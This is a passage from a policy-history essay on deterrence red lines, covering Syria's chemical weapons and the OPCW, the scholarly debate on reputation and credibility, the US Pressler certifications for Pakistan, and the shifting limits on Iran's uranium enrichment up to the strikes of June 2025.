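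Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* recounts that in April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW's Executive Council inferred that Syria had not declared its whole programme, because it could not have dropped sarin in 2017 if it had given up all its sarin by 2014. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any weapons it still held, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

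In April 2021, four years after the attacks that prompted the decision, the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote in the organisation, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Syria remained a party to the convention, with all its duties. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", and it is hard to see how it harmed Assad.

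### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel bombed sites where it believed chemical weapons remained, to keep the weapons from the new rulers. The government of Ahmed al-Sharaa then agreed to cooperate with the OPCW, whose teams began visiting sites in March 2025.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (24 May 2026) estimates that more than 100 others may have played some part in the programme. Inspectors had visited over 20 of these by that date. They had found chemical warfare agent in decaying, buried barrels. The Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site in the Aleppo area. Inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026, when the war between Iran and the United States and Israel made it too dangerous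 to stay.

The largest discovery came after their return, in May 2026, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, together with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents, at several sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. A Syrian envoy said there were more than 70 munitions, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). He said the searches had also found raw ingredients for sarin and a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used in making it. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the rockets were of the same type as those fired at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame before anyone had properly examined the material.

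Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The munitions Syria later declared in June were empty, so they are better evidence of concealment than of an arsenal ready for use. Syria also declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the United Nations' transcript of a Council meeting in September, records the US delegate comparing the bombs to those used on Khan Shaykhun.

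In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reported that this was the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014, and that Syria was holding 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme. The search has continued. On 24 November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that a team had identified what it believed to be more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons early that month, according to a report for Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Flatoff reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

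The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to resolve all of them first, but in November 2025 the members relaxed that condition by allowing the Council to take progress into account. They had good reason to do so, because the people who had hidden the weapons were no longer in power, and their successors had opened the sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

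The discoveries also mean that Obama's defenders can no longer say the threat of force disarmed Syria. The 2013 deal removed most of what Syria was willing to declare, and Assad could not use the chemicals that had left the country. But his government kept enough of the programme to use sarin again.

### Whether opponents judge by past conduct

Many of Obama's critics argue that by failing to strike in 2013 he weakened American threats everywhere. This charge is broader than the claim that he weakened the ban on chemical weapons. The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux* argues that Ghouta put that ban at risk far beyond Syria, and the hundreds of attacks that followed probably weakened it further. The broader charge assumes that states judge an opponent's credibility, meaning how likely it is to carry out a threat, by whether it carried out earlier ones.

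The political scientist Daryl Press tested that assumption in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He examined how governments assessed their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961 and over Cuba in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. If past conduct mattered most, Western officials should have taken his threats less seriously each time, but they took them more seriously as Soviet military power grew. Press concluded that leaders judge threats by the balance of power and the interests at stake in the present dispute, and that a country gains nothing by fighting to maintain its record.

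Jonathan Mercer had reached a similar conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), from a study of European crises before the First World War. He argued that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. An adversary welcomes a retreat, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances and doesn't count on another. An ally dislikes the retreat and may decide that its friend is unreliable. On this theory, Obama's decision did more harm in Paris, where the government had been ready to join the strike, than in Moscow. Russian officials could see the circumstances behind it, since the British government had lost a vote and Obama was about to lose one.

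Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, reply that Press and Mercer refuted a theory hardly anyone holds, that a state's most recent conduct determines what everyone expects of it. They also doubt that crises between great powers in the early twentieth century or the Cold War reveal much about a superpower confronting a small state. In their own theory, a threat is credible if the state making it defines the forbidden act, shows that it cares about the issue, has the means to punish and has shown that it is willing to do so. Past conduct is part of the evidence for that willingness.

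Harvey and Mitton's evidence comes from American confrontations with smaller opponents in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. In August 1995, NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs, then paused for talks. Their commander, Ratko Mladić, still refused to withdraw his heavy weapons from around Sarajevo, and gave way only after more than a week of renewed bombing. Harvey and Mitton think years of abandoned threats had led him to expect NATO to stop. In late 1998, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević told an American envoy he was sure "the bombing will be very polite". Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Saddam Hussein expected air strikes alone, as in 1998, or at worst an invasion that stopped short of Baghdad, as in 1991.

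These cases are a problem for Mercer's argument, because Milošević and Saddam treated American weakness as a lasting trait. But they also weaken the case for fighting to protect a reputation. NATO's bombing in Bosnia did not convince Milošević of American resolve, the long air campaign over Kosovo did not convince Saddam, and each man found a precedent that suited him. Harvey and Mitton accept that Milošević probably had other reasons too, and they do not try to measure how much reputation contributed.

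*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, uses statistics instead. It argues that case studies of crises are a poor test of reputation's effects, because a state with a strong reputation faces fewer challenges to begin with, and challengers have already taken reputation into account by the time a crisis starts. In a large dataset of militarised disputes between states, countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. This is the best evidence that reputation matters in general. It is harder to apply to Syria, because a president who called off a strike in exchange for a disarmament agreement did not plainly back down. States that yield may also differ from others in ways that invite challenges, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

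Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) examines the reputations of individual leaders rather than countries. It combines survey experiments with archival research on how Soviet officials saw Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. Lupton found that leaders acquired their own reputations, largely from what they said and did early in their time in office, and that first impressions were hard to change. If she is right, any damage from 2013 attached mainly to Obama and would have faded when Trump took over. Obama was also in his fifth year as president in 2013, so foreign governments had already formed a view of him.

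The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Press says that opponents judge a state's interests, and Harvey and Mitton answer that opponents often learn about those interests from the state's past conduct. When the United States let a dozen or so small gas attacks pass before Ghouta, Assad could conclude either that Obama was irresolute or that Obama cared little about Syria. Either conclusion would have led Assad to expect little response to the next attack, so we can't tell from his later behaviour which one he drew.

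Harvey and Mitton regard September 2013 as a success for American reputation, because Assad gave in to a threat that earlier American wars had made believable. Their account therefore does not support the charge against Obama. They also wrote that Syria had disclosed its stockpiles and was complying with the agreement. The discoveries of 2026 disprove that, but Harvey and Mitton may still be right about why Assad signed.

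### Russia and Crimea

Russian forces seized Crimea from Ukraine in late February 2014, six months after Obama turned to Congress. Senator McCain blamed the crisis on what he called Obama's feckless foreign policy, and many others have since made the same connection.

Russia had strong reasons of its own to seize Crimea, although the timing fits the claim that the American retreat in Syria encouraged it. Protesters in Kyiv had just driven out a president friendly to Moscow, and Russia's Black Sea Fleet had its main base in Crimea. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, so Putin could have predicted that it would not fight even without the Syrian retreat. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush, whom few people considered reluctant to use force, was president. Obama warned of consequences over Crimea, without threatening force, and then imposed sanctions.

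Theories in which reputation matters give this claim only limited support. Harvey and Mitton expect lessons to carry over between similar cases, and a confrontation with a nuclear power in Europe has little in common with the punishment of a weak state in the Middle East. They cite George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that when a great power abandons a commitment, the states with reason to worry are those it values about as much as the one it abandoned. On this view, Ukraine might have had reason to worry in 2014, but NATO's members did not.

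Later events also give some reason to doubt the view that a strike on Syria would have protected Ukraine. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and 2018, and Russia still launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Defenders of the view can answer that the strikes were too small, or that the retreat had already damaged American credibility.

In a Newsweek article, *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later*, DePetris (2023) doubts that a strike in 2013 would have changed much even in Syria, but concedes that nobody can prove it. He is a fellow at a think tank that favours military restraint, but the 2017 strike was a rough test of his view, and the attacks that followed it suggest that he is right about Assad. There is no comparable test for Putin. Historians have used captured Iraqi records to study what Saddam said in private about American resolve. If the Kremlin's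 records for February 2014 ever become public, they may show whether Putin or his advisers mentioned Syria, but not what Putin would have done if Obama had ordered the strike.

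## US nuclear limits for Pakistan, 1976 to 1998

With Pakistan, the US Congress tried to deny presidents the kind of choice Obama later had over whether to punish Syria. It passed laws that would end American aid to any country that crossed certain nuclear limits. During the 1980s Pakistan crossed nearly all of them and kept its aid, while successive administrations maintained that they were obeying the law.

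### The Symington and Glenn amendments

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India. In 1976 the US Congress passed the Symington amendment, which ended economic and military aid to any country that imported uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards. The Glenn amendment of 1977 did the same for technology to reprocess spent fuel for plutonium, the other route to a bomb, and also penalised nuclear tests.

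Pakistan had contracted to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), shows that President Jimmy Carter's officials were reluctant to apply the law. In June 1977 two of them argued that the restrictions did not apply as long as Washington was still trying to stop the sale. Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, wondered whether they could make that case or were "just asking for (a) forbearance, or (b) trouble". In September the administration cut off development aid without announcing it. France cancelled the contract the next year, and in October 1978 the United States told Pakistan that aid could resume.

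By then Pakistan was well advanced on the other route, uranium enrichment. The metallurgist A.Q. Khan had brought home stolen Dutch designs for enrichment centrifuges, and his agents were buying parts across Europe for a plant at Kahuta. Congress had anticipated this, but the intelligence agencies had not. In April 1978 a CIA study that ignored enrichment estimated that even a crude Pakistani bomb was "many years away".

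The agencies had good evidence of the plant by January 1979, but senior officials chose not to invoke the Symington amendment because they considered Pakistan too important. In March Christopher confronted General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977. According to the US ambassador, neither Zia nor his foreign minister denied that Pakistan was trying to build a bomb, and both refused to stop. The State Department's lawyers then found a clear violation, and on 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid, but Zia continued the nuclear program.

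### The waiver after the invasion of Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States wanted to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. Within two weeks, the US defence secretary told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that it would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered Zia $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". Carter also sought a waiver that would last as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb.

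Congress granted a waiver only in 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president. It ran until September 1987 and came with a $3.2 billion aid programme. Pakistan was also to buy F-16 fighter-bombers. Congress required aid to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reproduces the secretary of state's assurance to a worried senator that the administration would "in all probability" cut off aid after a test.

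Congress granted this waiver openly. It knew that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant and voted to pay for Pakistan's help in Afghanistan anyway. But in practice the limit had moved from importing enrichment equipment to exploding a bomb, and Pakistan could do nearly everything it wanted short of an explosion. Its foreign minister had reportedly told American officials in 1979 that a nuclear capability was valuable to possess, not to use.

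The administration tried to fill the gap with private warnings. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that the United States knew his agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia denied everything, and Walters reported that Zia was either ignorant of the facts or the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. That December Reagan gave Zia four limits in person: Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, share the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel without them.

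None of the four covered enrichment, which was how Pakistan was actually making its bomb material.

### The 5% warning

Reagan's advisers tried to close this gap in 1984. Zia had told the US ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, the level suitable for power reactors, and Washington wanted the promise in writing. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents an argument among the agencies about what to threaten if Zia broke it. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid. He told Reagan that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began stockpiling weapons.

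The letter that Reagan signed on 12 September 1984 was a compromise. It said that enrichment above 5% would have "the same implications for our security program and relationship" as the acts he had discussed with Zia in 1982. The letter did not spell out those implications or mention a cut-off, so Zia would have had to rely on what he remembered from 1982. The talking points drafted for the ambassador who was to deliver the letter did not include any penalties either.

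Zia wrote back in November that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and would do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration, but he did not mention 5%. Some White House staff wanted to hold back a planned sale of air-to-air missiles until he gave a better answer. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

The new line specified exactly what was forbidden and had a technical rationale, since power reactors rarely need uranium enriched above 5%. But inspectors had no access to Kahuta, so only the intelligence agencies could tell whether Pakistan was respecting the limit, and the administration alone could decide what to do with their findings.

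### What the president had to certify

Senators who distrusted Zia wanted a legal condition on aid. In 1984 Alan Cranston and John Glenn proposed requiring the president to certify that Pakistan neither had nor was developing a nuclear weapon, which no president could have done truthfully. The White House and its allies in Congress won support for a weaker text, which passed in August 1985 and became known as the Pressler amendment after one of its sponsors, the Republican senator Larry Pressler. In a memoir extract published by Penguin, Pressler concedes that Cranston's version would probably have cut off aid sooner.

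Under the U.S. Code (22 USC 2375), the president had to write to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in each fiscal year in which the United States was to give Pakistan aid. The letter had to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the proposed aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. Without this letter, the United States could not give Pakistan aid or sell it military equipment. The rule at first covered both economic and military aid, but Congress later limited it to military aid.

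On paper, the Pressler amendment was stricter than the Symington amendment. In 1979 officials had delayed the Symington penalty for months by not making a formal finding against Pakistan, but under the Pressler amendment, aid stopped if the president did nothing. The weakness was in what he had to certify. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* distinguishes the first statement, which was factual, from the second, which was a judgment, and argues that the amendment as a whole favoured continued aid. The factual statement depended on the meaning of "possess", which the amendment did not define, and the judgment was a prediction that nobody could disprove in time.

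The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a secret memorandum from Adelman to the White House, explains that officials defined possession of a nuclear device as having either a fully assembled device or all the elements needed to assemble one quickly. Pakistan therefore could not meet the US condition simply by keeping a complete bomb in pieces. The president could still certify that Pakistan had no device if it lacked one piece, or if American intelligence had not confirmed that it had every piece. As Pakistan came closer to completing a bomb, his certification depended more on what his agencies could not see.

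### Five certifications

Reagan certified Pakistan for the first time in 1985. That December the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying to confirm a source's claim that Pakistan had produced an atomic weapon in early October. By June 1986 Adelman was reporting that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices, which it could not have done without breaking the 5% pledge. When American officials confronted Zia with the evidence, he lied again, and production continued. Adelman could see no basis for his agency to make a convincing certification that year.

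He proposed that Reagan force a choice by telling Pakistan's prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo, who was due in Washington in July, that he had halted all action on military sales until a review of Pakistan's enrichment was complete. The State Department preferred hints, and its briefing book for the visit described certification as "very problematic" without some Pakistani restraint. The book estimated that Kahuta, running at capacity, could produce enough material for several nuclear devices a year, but concluded that Pakistan did not possess one. In Washington, Junejo publicly reaffirmed the 5% enrichment limit, which Pakistan had already broken.

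Reagan certified again on 27 October. Within days, the newspaper article *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* disclosed intelligence reports, considered reliable inside the administration, that Pakistan was enriching uranium to 93.5%, which is weapons grade.

In 1987 Zia announced that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. That July, US customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta. The arrest raised the possibility of an aid cutoff under the Solarz amendment of 1985, which barred aid to countries that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States but allowed a waiver. Summaries of Adelman's memos in a University of Maryland digital archive show that he urged the administration to use the amendment because doing nothing would further damage "presidential credibility". A court convicted Pervez later that year. On 17 December Reagan told the Speaker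 of the House that he had "concluded that Pakistan does not possess a nuclear explosive device" (Reagan 1987, *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*, as quoted in the archive entry). Congress showed its doubts by letting the Symington waiver lapse for a time and then renewing it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan had requested.

In November 1988 Reagan signed the certification again, but warned Congress that as Pakistan's capabilities grew, it might become impossible to make such judgments with any certainty. George H.W. Bush signed the last certification on 5 October 1989. His *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush 1989) repeated the two statutory statements in a single sentence and gave no reasons.

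The five certifications were not necessarily all lies. American intelligence may never have confirmed a complete set of parts before 1990, and the State Department assessed that Pakistan had no device. But the law gave the administration a reason not to find out. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that certification would become impossible if Pakistan told them the truth about its programme. In 1987 an assistant secretary of state warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". By then Washington was really defending a limit on publicity about the programme.

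### Why certification stopped

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In September 1990 Representative Stephen Solarz urged Bush to end aid to Pakistan, and a House committee was soon considering a cutoff, according to headlines collected in *1990 Pakistan Special Weapons News*. That October Bush did not certify, and the penalty took effect. Five years later, Pressler (1995) told the Senate that the United States had still not delivered 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered.

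Pakistan's programme had also advanced. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British diplomatic document from about 1991, which reports a meeting in Islamabad about the conditions for resuming certification. The Pakistanis claimed to have met two American conditions, including a halt to producing highly enriched uranium. Domestic politics prevented them from meeting the third, which was to destroy their bomb cores and other components. The American envoy, Reginald Bartholomew, replied that no president could certify a country that had cores.

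If American intelligence learned of the cores only in 1990, Bush had a sound reason to stop certifying. But new evidence probably does not fully explain the change. Four years earlier, Adelman had found the case for certifying inadequate even under the administration's own definition, and Reagan then certified three more times. By 1990 the evidence was stronger, but the United States also had much less to lose by acting on it.

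### The case for the waivers

Defenders of the policy argue that the Afghan war had to come first. Arms for the resistance passed through Pakistan, and in September 1985 the CIA judged that if Washington cut off aid, Zia would reduce his support for the fighters, speed up his nuclear work and might even lose power. The United States achieved its main goal when the Soviets withdrew.

This argument is a good defence of the 1981 waiver but a weaker one of the certifications. If the war justified tolerating a Pakistani bomb, the administration could have asked Congress to waive the Pressler condition too. It had reason to expect a refusal, since Adelman had warned in 1984 that Congress would "move overwhelmingly to end aid" if Pakistan began stockpiling. Certification allowed presidents to avoid asking, but it required them to make a yearly statement that their own arms control director did not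 find convincing.

The record gives little support to the other defence, that American aid and the threat of losing it slowed Pakistan down. State Department analysts suggested in 1984 that a Pakistan well supplied with conventional weapons would feel less need for nuclear ones. But in 1981 the department had believed that Pakistan could probably build a workable device and lacked only the material for it, and Pakistan made that material during the years of generous aid. Export controls may have delayed this, but they did not depend on the waivers.

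It is harder to judge whether an aid cut-off would have done better. Adelman thought Zia would stop enriching if he faced a stark choice, partly because he already had some bomb-grade uranium. He admitted that if Zia refused, Washington might have to back down and lose credibility. The 1979 suspension had achieved nothing. After the 1990 penalty, however, Pakistan claimed to have stopped making highly enriched uranium, which years of warnings had not achieved. By then it had bomb cores, which it refused to give up. Pressure in 1984 or 1986 might have kept the stockpile smaller, but it probably would not have left Pakistan unable to build a bomb.

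### Sanctions and the tests of May 1998

Congress began to loosen the sanctions in 1995 with the Brown amendment, which Pressler opposed. The amendment ended his law's ban on non-military aid and authorised the transfer of some military equipment, but not the F-16s.

Pakistan had still not tested a weapon, so the limit set in 1981 formally held. It had refrained from testing both while receiving American aid and during nearly eight years without most of it, which makes it doubtful that the aid was the main reason. Testing was also less necessary than it had once seemed. Notes on a June 1985 State Department paper, which Burr published, indicate that Energy Department experts thought Pakistan could be highly confident in its design without a nuclear explosion.

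India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested its own on 28 May, although further sanctions were certain, and the Glenn amendment's penalties applied to both countries. Congress soon gave the president new powers to lift them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1999), he could waive a military or export restriction if he certified to Congress that it would not serve US national security. He would lose this power for either country if it tested again.

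## The moving limits on Iran's uranium enrichment, 2003 to 2026

For most of the past two decades, outside governments knew far more about Iran's uranium enrichment than they had known about Pakistan's. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, measured how much uranium Iran had enriched and to what level, and reported the figures several times a year. The limits on Iran moved anyway, because the governments that set them could not agree on how much enrichment to tolerate or how to respond when Iran exceeded that amount.

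The dispute began in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids it to make nuclear weapons and requires it to accept inspections but does not forbid enrichment. Iran says its programme is peaceful. Western officials suspect it had a secret weapons programme until 2003, according to the journalist Liechtenstein (2026) in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*.

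| Date | Declarer and limit | Threatened consequence | Iran's enrichment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | IAEA board: suspend all enrichment | Referral to the UN Security Council, by implication | Small tests only |
| July 2006 | UN Security Council: suspend all enrichment | Sanctions | About 3.5% |
| September 2012 | Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu: never hold enough 20% uranium for one bomb | Military action, by implication | 20%, with under half the forbidden amount in stock |
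| July 2015 | Iran and six powers: at most 3.67%, and at most 300 kg | Return of UN sanctions | Up to 5% |
| 2021 | The 2015 limits, which the US had abandoned but the other powers still upheld | Return of UN sanctions | 20% from January, 60% from April |
| July 2022 | US President Joe Biden: no nuclear weapon | Use of "all elements" of US national power | 60% |
| May 2025 | US envoy Steve Witkoff: no enrichment at all | Bombing | 60%, with about 400 kg in stock |
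| February 2026 | President Donald Trump: no enrichment at all | Military action | No known enrichment, but an unverified stock at 60% |

Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed it early in 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council that year. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Council carried out its threat, but Iran kept enriching. Zero enrichment was a good focal point, but by then the demand was compellent, because Iran could satisfy it only by shutting down a working plant.

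### Why the percentages mislead

An enrichment level is the percentage of uranium that is the fissile isotope U-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7%, and weapons need about 90%. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, so uranium at 20% is closer to weapons grade than it looks.

About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are U-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven U-235 atoms in 175. Going from 4% to 20% means removing another 140, going from 20% to 60% about 23, and going from 60% to 90% only about four.

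Real plants also lose some U-235 in their waste, and removing an atom takes more effort at some stages than at others. Engineers therefore measure enrichment in units of separative work. By the usual published estimates, enriching uranium to about 4% takes some 70% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Enriching it to 20% takes about 90% of that work, and enriching it to 60% takes 98 or 99%. The exact figures depend on how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste.

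A limit on the enrichment level alone is therefore weak. A country could stay at 4%, build up a large stock and finish most of the enrichment work for several bombs. Reagan's 5% line for Pakistan had this gap. A useful limit also has to restrict the quantity of uranium, and preferably the number of centrifuges, which determines how fast a country can do the remaining work.

### The line at the United Nations

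On 27 September 2012, Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it with a marker pen. The drawing's marks at 70% and 90% showed shares of the work towards a bomb, though many viewers took them for enrichment levels. He said that Iran had completed the first stage and would complete the second, producing a bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium, by the following summer at the latest. His red line was that Iran must not complete this second stage.

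Netanyahu did not say how much enriched uranium would cross his red line. Analysts worked out that he meant about 240 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20%, roughly what Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes his line as the 20% enrichment level itself, but Iran had already reached that level when he spoke. It had been enriching to about 20% since February 2010 to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

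He did not say what Israel would do, either. He predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear red line, and he was pressing Obama to adopt the same limit. Obama, who had drawn his red line on Syrian chemical weapons a month earlier, kept to the looser limit that Iran must not obtain a nuclear weapon.

Iran stayed below Netanyahu's line by changing the form of its uranium. According to the IAEA's quarterly reports, it had made about 280 kg of gas enriched to 20% by February 2013, more than the presumed limit, but held only about 167 kg as gas. It had set aside most of the rest for conversion into oxide powder for reactor fuel. By November 2013 it had made about 410 kg and still held 196 kg as gas. That month it agreed with the six powers to stop enriching to 20%, and in 2014 it diluted or converted all the remaining gas.

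Netanyahu's supporters can point out that Iran had the centrifuges to pass 240 kg and did not. The stock levelled off where one would expect if Iranian officials were watching the limit. Inspectors measured the stock regularly, so Iran could not have crossed the limit in secret, and Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so the implied threat was believable.

However, Iran had begun the conversion before Netanyahu drew the line. The IAEA's August 2012 report showed that about half of the 20% uranium was no longer in the stock of gas. Iran also had reasons to convert it that were unrelated to Israel, since the reactor needed fuel and sanctions were hurting the economy. The line was also incomplete, because Iran could turn much of the oxide back into gas within weeks or months. Over the following year, Iran increased the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz by more than half, and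 some were of a faster type. When the interim agreement took effect, Iran could have made a bomb's worth of material faster than it could have in September 2012, though it had never crossed the line.

The line probably influenced how Iran advanced. A government that wanted to avoid an attack had good reason to keep that one number down, and it gave up little by doing so. There is much less evidence that the line slowed the programme as a whole. Timing also helped, since the line had to hold for only 14 months before negotiations removed the material it covered.

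### The 2015 deal and the American exit

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it, in gas form. The deal also cut the number of working centrifuges and gave inspectors much greater access. Iran shipped most of its several tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

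The 3.67% limit was arbitrary in Altman's sense, because nothing in physics distinguishes it from 3.5% or 4%. The negotiators chose the combination of limits so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb if it broke the deal. They also ensured that no ally of Iran could block the penalty for a breach. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under the 2013 resolution on Syria, by contrast, Russia could veto any punishment.

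The limits held as long as all parties kept to the deal. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within them. Critics in the United States and Israel objected that the deal accepted enrichment in principle, let its main restrictions expire and ignored Iran's missiles. In May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and reimposed American sanctions.

Iran waited a year, then in July 2019 exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and, a few days later, the 3.67% enrichment limit, enriching to about 4.5%. It then used salami slicing openly, announcing a further breach about every two months and describing each as reversible. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021, soon after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, and to 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both the killing and the explosion.

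The United States had little left to threaten short of force, because Iran was already under the sanctions that were supposed to follow a breach. Britain, France and Germany could have restored the UN sanctions but waited until 2025, partly because they hoped to revive the deal. By early 2022 Iran again held more uranium enriched to 20% than Netanyahu's line would have allowed, as well as some enriched to 60%, but Israel did not attack. Biden promised that Iran would never acquire a nuclear weapon, but this set no clear limit on enrichment short of a weapon.

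### Stopping just short of a weapon

Iran had become a nuclear threshold state, which Levite and Dalton define as a country with the means to acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to. They argue that a country has passed the threshold once it has made the bomb's core and other components, even if it stores them separately. In their view, India and Pakistan were in this more advanced position in the 1990s.

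A country can stay at the threshold on purpose. Its leaders can satisfy both officials who want a bomb and those who don't, and put off choosing between them. They can demand concessions in return for going no further, or warn that an attack would push them into building a weapon. They may also feel freer to support armed groups abroad if they expect enemies to be cautious. In February 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation advertised the country's capability without admitting to a weapon, comparing the programme to a car for which Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, among other parts.

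The NPT forbids a member to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define where manufacture begins. IAEA inspectors mainly check nuclear material and have no routine mandate to investigate warhead design or missiles. A country can therefore make highly enriched uranium under inspection and cite the inspectors' reports to support its claim that the work is lawful.

A state that has declared a red line cannot easily tell whether a country that stops at the nuclear threshold is only pausing on the way to a bomb. The remaining steps are short and easy to hide, so the decision to punish depends on guesses about intentions. Levite and Dalton observe that governments in this position tend to procrastinate, hoping for better information and fearing that an attack would only delay the other side and might harden its determination to build a weapon. Israeli leaders debated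 a strike for years and acted, in this account, only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold. American intelligence agencies did not share that view, and had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

Few countries have stayed at the nuclear threshold for long. Some accepted an ally's protection instead, and others went on to build weapons. Staying there is also dangerous, because an enemy that wrongly believes a country intends to build a weapon may attack a programme that would have stopped short of one.

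### The strikes of June 2025

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave Iran two months to reach a new deal. In April his envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested on television that Iran could keep enriching to 3.67%, then said a day later that it had to end enrichment. In May Witkoff called enrichment a red line and ruled out even 1%, but Iran refused to stop enriching.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire ended the fighting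 two days later.

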